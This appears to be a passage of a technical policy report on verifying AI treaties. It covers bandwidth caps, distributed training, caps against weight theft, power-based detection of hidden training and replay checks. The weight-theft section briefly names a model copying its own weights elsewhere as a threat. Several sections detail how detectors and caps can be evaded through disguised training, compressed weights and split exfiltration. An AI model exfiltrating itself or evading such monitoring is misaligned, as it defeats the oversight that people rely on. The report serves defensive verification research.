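The cap would also cause practical problems. At 125 KB/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days, so the proposal allows a burst at full speed perhaps once every 48 hours. Each burst would let the pods synchronise once, but at Llama's training pace they would take almost 28,000 steps between bursts, far more than in any method discussed below. Pods that generate images or video would probably exceed the cap and need separate supervision.

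An operator might instead try pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next pod. For a model designed to keep those results small, the cap would allow about 12.5 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million per second during Llama's training.

### The A800, the H800 and DeepSeek

The US government had already tried a much looser limit on connections between chips. Its October 2022 export rule created the chip category 3A090, which took effect on 21 October, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A chip fell into the category only if it exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the combined speed of its connections. The speed threshold was 600 GB/s, counting both directions.

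A chip could therefore avoid the restrictions by falling below either threshold, and Nvidia chose to slow the links. The A800 was an A100 with its NVLink speed cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was an H100 cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. Both kept their peak speed at the arithmetic used in AI training. Nvidia said that buyers could not reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and published it in December 2024. Two of its papers, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), explain how its engineers coped with the slower links.

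- They avoided tensor parallelism in training. This technique splits single multiplications across chips and needs the fastest links of all.
- V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers, so less data crossed the slower network between servers.
- They sent part of this data as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.
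- They wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that carries out one batch's communication during another batch's computing. Without it, communication would have taken about as long as computing.

The most visible cost was that 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 handled communication instead of arithmetic, about 15% of the chip. A rough calculation suggests that the overall loss was moderate too. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU-hours, which gives

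6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² / (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 s) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip.

The same formula gives about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ for Llama 3.1 405B on unrestricted H100s, so DeepSeek got about 12% less out of each chip. The comparison is imperfect. V3 used faster 8-bit arithmetic for many of its multiplications, which hides some of the loss, but it is also a mixture-of-experts model, which needs more communication on any chip. The software also took engineers time to write, but DeepSeek can reuse it, and so can anyone who reads the papers.

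By the time V3 came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had revised the October 2022 controls on advanced chips. It replaced the link threshold with limits on processing power, in some cases relative to chip size. This ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China. Their replacement there, the H20, had NVLink at the full 900 GB/s but about 15% of the H100's processing power.

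This episode is good evidence against mild speed limits, but it provides little evidence about fixed sets. The H800 rule slowed the links inside a server, left the network between servers alone and let a buyer connect as many chips as it liked. A fixed set does roughly the opposite. The H800's 400 GB/s is also about three million times the proposed 1 Mb/s.

### Training that needs little communication

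New training methods are a more serious threat to fixed sets. The best-known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It divides the chips into groups called learners.

1. All learners start with the same weights θ, and each trains alone on its own data for H steps.
2. Each learner m computes how far its weights have moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
3. The learners exchange these differences and average them.
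4. An outer optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights, and the next round begins.

In DiLoCo, learners communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H but lets their models diverge between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that the learners' separate changes combine less well as a result, though it also cites evidence that DiLoCo can match ordinary training for the same amount of computing.

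Compression reduces the traffic further. The largest demonstration over the open internet so far is by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens with up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs. A round consisted of 30 steps and took 20 minutes. Each participant then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position, and carried most of the remainder over to the next round. The upload comes to

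72 × 10⁹ × (64 / 4,096) × 14 bits ≈ 2 GB,

compared with 288 GB for the full list at 32 bits per number. Communication took 70 seconds per round, so the GPUs were computing about 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give the speed limits as 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. Those look too low for the volume, because downloading the updates of about 17 participants at 500 Mb/s would take almost nine minutes. The figures fit if the limits applied to each GPU instead of each participant.

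The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. The model did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the model's training run used roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total and about 1/200 of a 10²⁶-operation run. Nobody has shown publicly that the method works for frontier models.

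The table compares the speeds that different activities need with the proposed cap.

| Activity or limit | Speed per pod, one direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B | 131 GB/s |
| The same, if developers could cut traffic 10,000-fold | 13.1 MB/s |
| Covenant-72B, uploads averaged over a round | 1.6 MB/s |
| Proposed cap between pods | 0.125 MB/s |
| Taking in text to answer prompts | 0.085 MB/s |

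Even with the 10,000-fold saving in the second row, training would need about 100 times more bandwidth than the 1 Mb/s cap allows. The cap would also have slowed the training of Covenant-72B. After every 20 minutes of computing, each upload would have taken over four hours, and the downloads about three days unless an outside server averaged and compressed the updates first. But for uploads, training now needs only about 18 times as much bandwidth as answering prompts, down from 1.5 million times, although the pods in the two cases differ in size.

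Bigger models would not restore the gap, because the size of a model's updates and its computing time grow roughly together. A regulator could lower the cap only slightly before it interfered with chatbots. An operator could also synchronise less often and accept a somewhat worse model.

Methods for training over slow links keep improving. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) deals with long texts split across several GPUs. An 800-million-parameter model trained more than 20 times slower over 300 Mb/s links than over 100 Gb/s links, but with compression it trained almost as fast over the slower links. In November, *SPICE* (2026) reported that when bandwidth is scarce, exchanging fewer numbers with more partners works better than the reverse.

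Large companies have their own reasons to want such methods. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, the latest version, mainly addresses hardware failures. Its learners never wait for one another, and a central program collects pieces of the model from whichever learners are ready. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, 16 loosely connected learners kept 86% of the cluster doing useful work, compared with 40% for a single tightly connected cluster. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips. The final models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. Research that weakens link limits will therefore probably continue even if no one wants to evade a treaty.

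A fixed set might still work for several years if the bandwidth cap is close to what text needs and somebody reviews it often. Even a cap of 100 Mb/s, about the speed of a home internet connection, no longer looks safe. Distributed training methods also make small data centres matter more. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include large, decentralised collections of chips among the things verifiers would have to rule out. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that advances in distributed training would weaken the case for governing AI through computing power.

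Link limits would also miss training that consists mostly of generating text. If a developer uses most of its computing power to have models write training material for other models, the pods doing that work look exactly like pods that serve customers.

### Slowing the theft of weights

A cap on outgoing data exploits the same difference in size between weights and text. If a data centre can send out no more than 1 MB/s, a thief who copies a terabyte of weights needs

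10¹² bytes / 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

That gives the developer's security staff time to notice. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in 2024. It addresses a real weakness, since Belfield wrote that year that no AI company met even the third of the five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues had defined at RAND. A company at the third level can likely stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

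The owner supports this cap, unlike a fixed set. The attacker may be a foreign intelligence service, an employee or a model trying to copy itself elsewhere, and the developer holds any keys. But the cap has to withstand a more patient opponent, because a thief would wait ten hours for a frontier model, while a ten-hour delay at every exchange would ruin a training run.

Thieves can also compress weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work suggesting that about one bit per parameter is feasible if the thief can do some retraining afterwards. A terabyte of 16-bit weights would then shrink to about 63 GB and could be stolen in 17 hours. If ten data centres hold the same model and each has its own cap, a thief with access to all of them can take a tenth from each and finish in under two hours.

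In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put what it called preliminary versions of such limits in place, as part of the stricter safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that somebody is stealing weights. The company expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very hard to complete a theft undetected. It said the work had also forced it to learn how data flows out of its systems. According to a July 2025 *Financial Times* report, OpenAI uses a blunter method, blocking outside connections unless somebody has approved them.

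Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the cap and mentions no dedicated physical device. The limit is therefore probably set in software and network settings, which an attacker with enough administrative access could change. A device that physically can't send data faster than 1 MB/s would withstand any attack through software, including one by a model. But it would have to be the only route for data out of the building, and Anthropic rents much of its computing power from cloud companies whose buildings it doesn't control.

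How much a cap would interfere with ordinary service depends on the size of the site. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, 100,000 GPUs would generate about 6 million tokens per second, or 13 MB/s without compression. At that rate, a terabyte could leave the site in 21 hours. Compressing the text to about one bit per token would bring the traffic below 1 MB/s, but pictures, video and the files that AI agents produce don't compress nearly as well. A one-way cap wouldn't affect loading a new model, because it doesn't limit incoming data.

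Moving weights between data centres is harder to reconcile with a cap, because a developer needs a fast, approved channel for the transfer and a thief will look for that channel first. Training across several sites with a method like Decoupled DiLoCo would keep such a channel in constant use, since the learners continually send pieces of the model to the central program.

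## Detecting training from telemetry and power draw

A verifier could leave chips connected and watch for training, rather than limit the links between them to make large training runs impossible. This would suit an agreement that lets data centres answer prompts but restricts how they train models. Every operation uses energy, so a chip's power draw carries some information about its work. Most early tests involved operators who weren't trying to hide training. In 2026, several groups measured how well detection works when the operator, or a customer renting the operator's chips, disguises it.

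### Why training looks different from inference

Inference, or using a trained model to answer prompts, consists only of forward passes, in which data goes through the model's layers to produce a prediction. A training step has three phases.

1. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions about a batch of training data.
2. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers to calculate the gradients, which takes about twice as many operations.
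3. In the optimizer update, the chip uses the gradients to change the model's parameters.

Training on a piece of text takes about three times as many operations as inference on the same text. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this as a physical constraint that no disguise can remove. The constraint is less useful for detection when the verifier doesn't know how much text the chip processed, which is usually the case, because training on 1,000 tokens takes about as many operations as inference on 3,000.

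The sequence of phases is more revealing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the optimizer update distinguishes training most clearly. The chip's arithmetic circuits are busy during the other two phases, but the update involves little arithmetic for each number it moves. The chip therefore probably spends most of the update waiting for its memory, and the current drops briefly. This dip does not occur during inference.

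Average readings are comparatively poor at distinguishing training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 inference configurations on an H100, and 101 of them did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does. Reading a long prompt, for example, keeps the arithmetic circuits as busy as the forward pass of a training step, because it is the same calculation. (Generating an answer one token at a time looks quite different because memory speed limits it.) Detectors therefore rely heavily on how the readings change over time.

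### Counters on the chip and probes outside it

The cheapest sensors to use are those already on the chip. Nvidia's GPUs report their power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and a few other figures through a software interface called NVML. Reading these figures does not slow the GPU down, and they contain no weights or training data. But the operator's software collects them, and it could replay figures recorded during permitted work. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that anyone with full control of the host can also reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. A cloud company can use the counters to supervise its customers, who don't control the host. To supervise the cloud company itself, a verifier would need a trusted way to read the counters, which a later section discusses.

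Monfared and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't require trusting the host or the chip. The verifier sends puzzles, such as large matrix multiplications, to the GPU at random times and measures how long the answers take. If other work occupies the GPU's circuits or memory, the answers come late. These delays may reveal how heavily somebody is using the chip, but not what they are using it for. The team presents the timings as heuristic indicators rather than proofs.

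A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by using its own probe. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around a GPU's power cables, where it picks up the magnetic field of the current. Engineers call such a physical trace of computation a side channel. The probe measures only one quantity, while NVML reports several, but the probe can take millions of readings per second, compared with a few dozen for NVML. It needs no secret key and no cooperation from Nvidia. But someone has to install it and stop the operator from tampering with it, which probably requires constant on-site supervision.

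Measuring power outside the GPU can reveal activity that the GPU's own telemetry misses. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer with a gaming GPU to a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with NVML's during 49 workloads. During ordinary work, the computer drew 68 to 80 W more than the GPU reported. During some kinds of disguised training, the difference rose to between 180 and 230 W because the disguise kept the CPU busy, and NVML does not record the CPU's power use.

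Operators may object that a probe reveals too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used side channels to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. A probe precise enough to detect training might also leak trade secrets. Taking fewer samples would presumably reduce that risk, and Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest the verifier would lose little accuracy.

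### Telling training from other work

In June, Rahman and Tajdari published the largest test that uses Nvidia's own readings. They recorded nine readings once per second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs covered training, inference and other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They built a random forest, a program in which hundreds of decision trees vote, that recognised training from 30 seconds of readings with 98.2% accuracy. When they tested it on each GPU model after leaving that model out of its examples, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%, so a verifier may not need new recordings for every new chip.

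False alarms would be a nuisance in large data centres. The program wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second windows that contained no training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 GPUs at any moment in a data centre with 100,000 GPUs used only to answer prompts. A verifier can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold or waiting for repeated alarms, but would then miss some training or notice it later.

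Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they disguised training, gave the detector examples of the new disguise, and looked for another one that worked. This produced 20 families of disguise. To estimate accuracy on unfamiliar disguises, they left each family out of the detector's examples in turn and tested on it. Average accuracy was 92.2%, and at least 99.6% when the disguised training ran on several GPUs. They designed two of the families with full knowledge of an earlier version of the detector. The detection rate was 87% for one of these and 43% for the other, the lowest of all 20. Once the detector had examples of those disguises, it recognised all of them. A verifier that uses this method therefore has good reason to keep its detector secret and update it often.

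In September, Gargiulo and Kulp tested the outside probe. They made 930 five-second recordings on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, at about ten million samples per second. The recordings covered training and inference with 17 open-weight models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector, also a random forest, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common group. When they kept only one sample in 256, accuracy was still 94.6%, so a much slower and cheaper probe might be enough.

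Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training with four kinds of disguise. In the models they timed, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so the same amount of training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. They tested the detector on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It recognised at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% under the hardest. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip during the optimizer update raised the result for the hardest disguise to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may do less well against others.

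### Checking a chip against its declared work

Both detectors learn from examples of forbidden work and may miss a disguise that nobody has thought of. A verifier could instead ask the operator to declare what a chip does, record the chip's current during that work, and investigate whenever the current looks different. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach with one H200, a small language model of 168 million parameters and 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector had examples only of the declared work, which was reading prompts, generating text and idling.

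It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. The monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. (In 47 of them an alarm was already on at the start, probably left over from the episode before.)

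The rate of false alarms is harder to judge. The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for most of that time and generated text for only 28 minutes. The lack of alarms in those 28 minutes is still statistically compatible with a true rate of six an hour, which would be far too many for a building full of GPUs.

The detector depends on recordings of declared work, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chip. If a permitted activity is missing from the recordings, the alarm goes off whenever the chip performs it. In a test where the detector had no examples of idling, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong. Training that gets into the recordings is more dangerous, because the detector may then accept training as normal and miss it later, with no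 false alarms to alert the verifier.

Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors watch the recording sessions and regularly run known training to check that the alarm still works. They should also record on several days, because in one test, a detector based on about four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the text generation on other days.

An alarm from this monitor also gives less information than one from a detector that recognises training. It shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be training, a weather simulation or a last-minute change of plan. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation. The method seems workable for a company that serves a few models of its own. But a cloud provider would have to declare and record thousands of customers' programs, and Kimpson did not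 test how well the method works with a long list.

The November study also casts some doubt on the 97% figure. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors from their published recordings and tested them on the new recordings. The version built with examples of disguised training recognised all the training, but it also flagged every window in which the model was reading prompts. The version built without those examples flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading, but it missed one disguised run. The two set-ups used different sampling rates and filters, so this is not an exact replication, but it suggests that accuracy depends a lot on how closely the new work resembles the recordings used to build the detector.

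### How much hidden work a power meter can miss

If an agreement limits the amount of computation, the verifier also needs to know how many operations ran. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) calculates how many undeclared operations cannot be ruled out from power measurements. It assumes that the verifier has a perfect record of the energy a chip used and knows that the declared work took place.

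The number of operations a chip has performed is hard to infer from its energy use because the energy per operation varies. On an A100, the data-centre GPU before the H100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the same amount of energy could power about 25 times as many of the least demanding operations as of the most demanding. Most of the difference comes from the number format, since a 32-bit multiplication uses far more circuitry than an 8-bit one, and some comes from the values of the numbers.

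Hidden work needs energy that the verifier cannot account for. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could have produced. Suppose the declared operations could have cost up to 2.19 picojoules each but actually cost 1.10. The operator can then spend the difference on hidden work, and the total still looks honest. The verifier is also unsure how much power the chip uses for things other than computing, which adds some more room. The energy limit is therefore

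hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of their possible cost + range of possible overhead) / cost of one hidden operation.

This limit rises as the declared work grows, because more declared work provides more cover.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. If declared work fills a share h of the machine, and hidden operations can run γ times as fast as declared ones, the capacity limit is

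hidden operations ≤ (1 − h) × γ.

Operations are measured here in machines, where one machine is all the operations the chip could perform in the declared format if it did nothing else. An A100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so γ is 2 if the declared work uses 16 bits and the hidden work uses 8. When declared work uses half the chip's capacity, the capacity limit alone leaves room for (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1 machine of hidden operations.

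The smaller of the time and energy limits applies, because hidden work needs time on the chip and must not use enough extra energy to reveal it. With the values measured on the A100, the energy limit is about 2.14h + 0.26.

| Share of the machine that declared work fills | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Most hidden work possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
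| 50% | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The worst case for the verifier is 1.16 machines, at the point where the two limits meet. This figure assumes that the verifier has confirmed the 16-bit format of the declared work. It also assumes that the operator has every advantage at once, with the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all using the least resources possible. There may be no real schedule that achieves this. The figure fell to 0.91 machines when Kimpson and colleagues replaced Nvidia's published peak speeds with the speeds their own programs reached.

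In an experiment, the team ran hidden work amounting to 0.41 of a machine on an A100, alongside declared work that filled about 22% of it. The total energy stayed within what a verifier would have had to accept. The true worst case for this verifier therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The verifier has to know or assume much more to reach 0.059. Each row of the next table includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

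| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work possible |
|---|---|
| The total energy, and that the declared work ran in 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
| What the declared work costs in energy, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as in two AI workloads that the team measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use the whole time, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

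Re-running the declared work, which the next section covers, brings the largest improvement but depends on the most doubtful condition. The comparison is valid only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip during the original run. According to Kimpson and colleagues, nobody can reliably check that today. Without the clock speed, the figure stays at about 1. The third row is a guess about the operator's intentions. It reasonably excludes pointless operations such as multiplying zeros, but other useful work may use less power than the two workloads the team measured.

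Kimpson and colleagues also consider the case where hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, as they think a secret frontier run very probably would. This assumption lowers the figure from 1.16 to 0.66. It is plausible for an A100 but looks weaker for newer chips, because DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for many of the multiplications in training V3.

Even 0.059 may be too much for a treaty. Suppose the figure applied to each of 100,000 A100s, which have a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second. In 90 days the operator could then hide up to

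0.059 × 10⁵ × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ per second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is more than the 10²⁵ that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a possible ceiling for a training run.

### The kind of work and the amount

A verifier could be almost certain that a chip is training and still have little idea how much computation it is doing. A probe can identify training with 97% accuracy because the detectors use the shape of the power trace over time, such as the dip at the end of each training step, which appears whether the step contains one trillion operations or three trillion. Even a perfect meter can miss a whole machine's worth of work because the bound uses only total energy, which can be the same for a few operations that each use a lot of energy as for many that each use little.

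The two kinds of figure also offer different levels of assurance. Detection rates describe the disguises the researchers tried, and a new disguise might evade detection more often. The 1.16 figure is meant to cover any use of the chip within the measured range of costs, including uses no operator would want.

If a rule bans a data centre from training at all, the verifier only has to recognise training. If the rule allows fine-tuning, or training below some limit, the verifier also has to estimate the size of each run, and power readings alone give a poor estimate.

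### From one GPU to a data centre

Ansari's April 2026 survey listed workload classification and power monitoring among the mechanisms ready to deploy. The equipment exists, but the evidence that it works against a hostile operator comes from very small set-ups. Gargiulo and Kulp used one H200, as did Kimpson, and the bound is based on measurements of individual A100s. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also describes tests on a single GPU. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight GPUs in one server, whereas a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

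Larger training runs might be easier to detect. Their GPUs compute together and then exchange gradients, and their power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange, so the load of the whole building rises and falls with every step. A single GPU has no partners to exchange gradients with, and the power draw of one A100, about 370 W, varied by only a few watts with each step. The total swing from N synchronised GPUs also grows in proportion to N, while the combined fluctuations of N independent GPUs grow only with √N. For 10,000 GPUs, the total is 10,000 times that of one GPU if they are synchronised, but only 100 times if they are independent.

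Kimpson, Baker and Graham used simulations to test this idea in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026). They looked for the rhythm with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a signal as its frequency drifts. With a meter taking at least two readings per second, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

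They then tried eight kinds of disguise. The most effective one hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows, but over a full day they detected 87% of the runs, with false alarms for about 0.1% of honest data centres. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result. One meter on the building's supply would also be much easier to install and guard than a clamp on each of 100,000 GPUs.

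These numbers are encouraging, but the power traces came from a model of a data centre. The part that simulates training is based on published measurements. The team wrote the inference part themselves and had no real traces to compare it with. The search also covers only rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, while Meta's training steps for Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds each, or 0.16 cycles per second. A verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer stretches of data. Training methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo, in which groups of chips don't wait for one another, would presumably replace one strong rhythm with several weaker ones.

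Permitted work can also draw power in a rhythm, so servers that process large batches of prompts in step may look like training and cause false alarms. Some data centres may also install energy storage to protect the grid from sudden swings in demand, and a large enough store would smooth out the rhythm before it reached the meter. The verifier could then place a second meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, which would have to charge and discharge in the same rhythm.

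No one has yet extended the bound on hidden operations to a whole data centre. An operator can divide the declared work among thousands of chips in many ways, and each division changes how much room each chip has left for hidden operations. A meter on the building would also record cooling and power conversion, which makes the overhead more uncertain and the bound looser. Finding undeclared chips elsewhere is a separate problem. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) approaches it through meters on the electricity grid.

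## Proving what was computed

Power readings can show that a chip is probably training, but not which model it is training, on what data or for how long. A law or treaty might depend on all these facts. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out how a developer could prove them to a government that doesn't trust it, and later treaty proposals have reused much of the scheme. The adversary is the chip's operator, which may be a company or a state.

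### Fingerprints, inspections and a training record

Shavit's scheme combines logs on the chips with records that the developer keeps.

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, a chip's firmware pauses its work and copies the model weights in its memory. It stores a hash of the copy on the chip, where only the firmware can write.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run. It contains the settings, the random seed, the data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved at intervals.
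3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners, look for signs of tampering and read out the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching weights and the record of the run that led to them.
5. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the results.
6. If the record holds up, the verifier uses it to check how much computation the run took and whether the data and methods followed the rules.

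The random timing matters because an operator who knew when the next snapshot was due could load innocent weights just before it.

The inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip. If 5% of the chips hold a log from a forbidden run, each random check misses with probability 0.95, and the chance that 60 checks find at least one such chip is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

This depends on the share of chips and hardly at all on their total number. If only 0.5% hold a relevant log, the inspectors need about 600 checks. Shavit estimates that finding a run of 10²⁵ operations among 100,000 H100s, with 90% probability and within a month, would take 771 inspections a year. Among ten million faster chips worldwide it would take about 232,000. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that is 232 people, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. (The guarantee covers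 runs that reach twice the legal limit, since a snapshot from before the limit proves nothing.)

The training records and the re-running need no new kind of chip. For the logs, the chip must accept only signed firmware, refuse older versions and attest to what it is running, and the firmware must be able to interrupt the chip and read its memory. The H100 already checks signatures and produces attestation reports, so much of this might need only new firmware, which Nvidia would have to write and sign. Shavit cites Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining as a similar mechanism, though miners defeated it. Shavit expects a state to get past such protections if it has physical possession of the chips, and so wants inspectors to examine them for damage.

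Even if the firmware is sound, finding the weights in memory is a problem, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt at first. In 2026 Ansari still rated such schemes as requiring research and development.

The developer might also forge the record. Step 5 comes from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for settling who owns a model. In an ownership dispute, the forger has only the finished model, whereas a developer under investigation has the true record and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the run cost. Researchers have since fooled the original check. Shavit suggests making developers start every run from a known random seed, so that they can't present one long run as several short ones. The chip could also log a hash of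 the planned data and settings before training begins, but this doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data as it goes.

### Why a repeated run gives different numbers

Re-running would be simple if a computer always gave the same answer. AI chips store numbers with few digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is 65,504,

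(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0,

because −65,503 needs more digits than the format has and becomes −65,504. Different chips add in different orders. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a four-term sum for which Nvidia's A100 returns 0.0020, the right answer, and its L40S returns 0. In training, each step starts from the previous step's result, so two honest runs slowly drift apart. Even a single machine can vary, since the order may depend on how many other requests it is handling. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although its random sampling was off.

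A verifier can allow for small differences in the numbers, but a cheater may then make changes small enough to pass. The alternative is to make the numbers match exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) does this by rounding each layer's output more coarsely and logging the rounding decisions, so that a verifier with a different GPU can round the same way. The logs take up a lot of storage.

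The most complete demonstration of exact replay is *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), from Gensyn, a company that builds infrastructure for decentralised AI. The researchers fixed the order of every sum, the random numbers and the sequence of the data, then trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s for about four weeks. Anyone can repeat any step on a single machine, such as a computer with a gaming GPU or an Apple processor, and get the same result down to the last bit. Few frontier developers would agree to train this way, because it cost about five times as much as ordinary training and the GPUs did useful work at only about 5% of their peak rate.

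Some of this overhead probably comes from requiring the same bits on very different machines. It is much lower when the verifier uses the same type of GPU as the developer. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a case where keeping sums in a fixed order slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%, and reports that DeepSeek-V4's training system is already deterministic from end to end. At least one leading developer therefore seems to have found the slowdown acceptable, presumably for its own engineering reasons. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and matched every bit.

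*Hawkeye* requires no changes to the developer's software and leaves the extra work to the verifier. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia GPUs round and add numbers, and wrote a program that reproduces their matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU. Its results matched the GPUs' in every test, with matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096. The verifier has to know which GPU did the work, and a CPU is far too slow to repeat more than small samples of it.

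### Checking within a tolerance

Allowing for small differences takes fewer resources and can work surprisingly well. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) first measures how much the gradients differ when honest operators run the same training on different GPUs. The verifier then repeats random stretches of the developer's run and rejects any whose gradients differ by more than that. The check caught every attempt to skip data, reuse old updates, lower the precision or tamper with the data. In another test, an attacker who knew the limits and stayed within them could not change the model's behaviour as intended. With fixed settings, the check wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work.

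The whole process added 14.3% to the computation needed for training. The developer had to save evidence only once every 2,000 steps, which cut storage almost 2,000-fold compared with saving it at every step. But Su and colleagues designed the process for customers who outsource fine-tuning. It relies on a committee with an honest majority and on a deposit that the provider loses if caught cheating. Losing the deposit would matter to a company but probably not to a government building a secret model.

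The verifier has to repeat more stretches to catch a small falsification than a large one. Xia and colleagues calculate that 10 random checks in a run of 200 steps have a 41% chance of picking a bad step if ten steps are bad, but only a 5% chance if one is. Someone who hides a forbidden training run has to falsify a large part of the record, so a few dozen checks should be enough. A backdoor may need only a few pieces of poisoned data, which random checks could easily miss.

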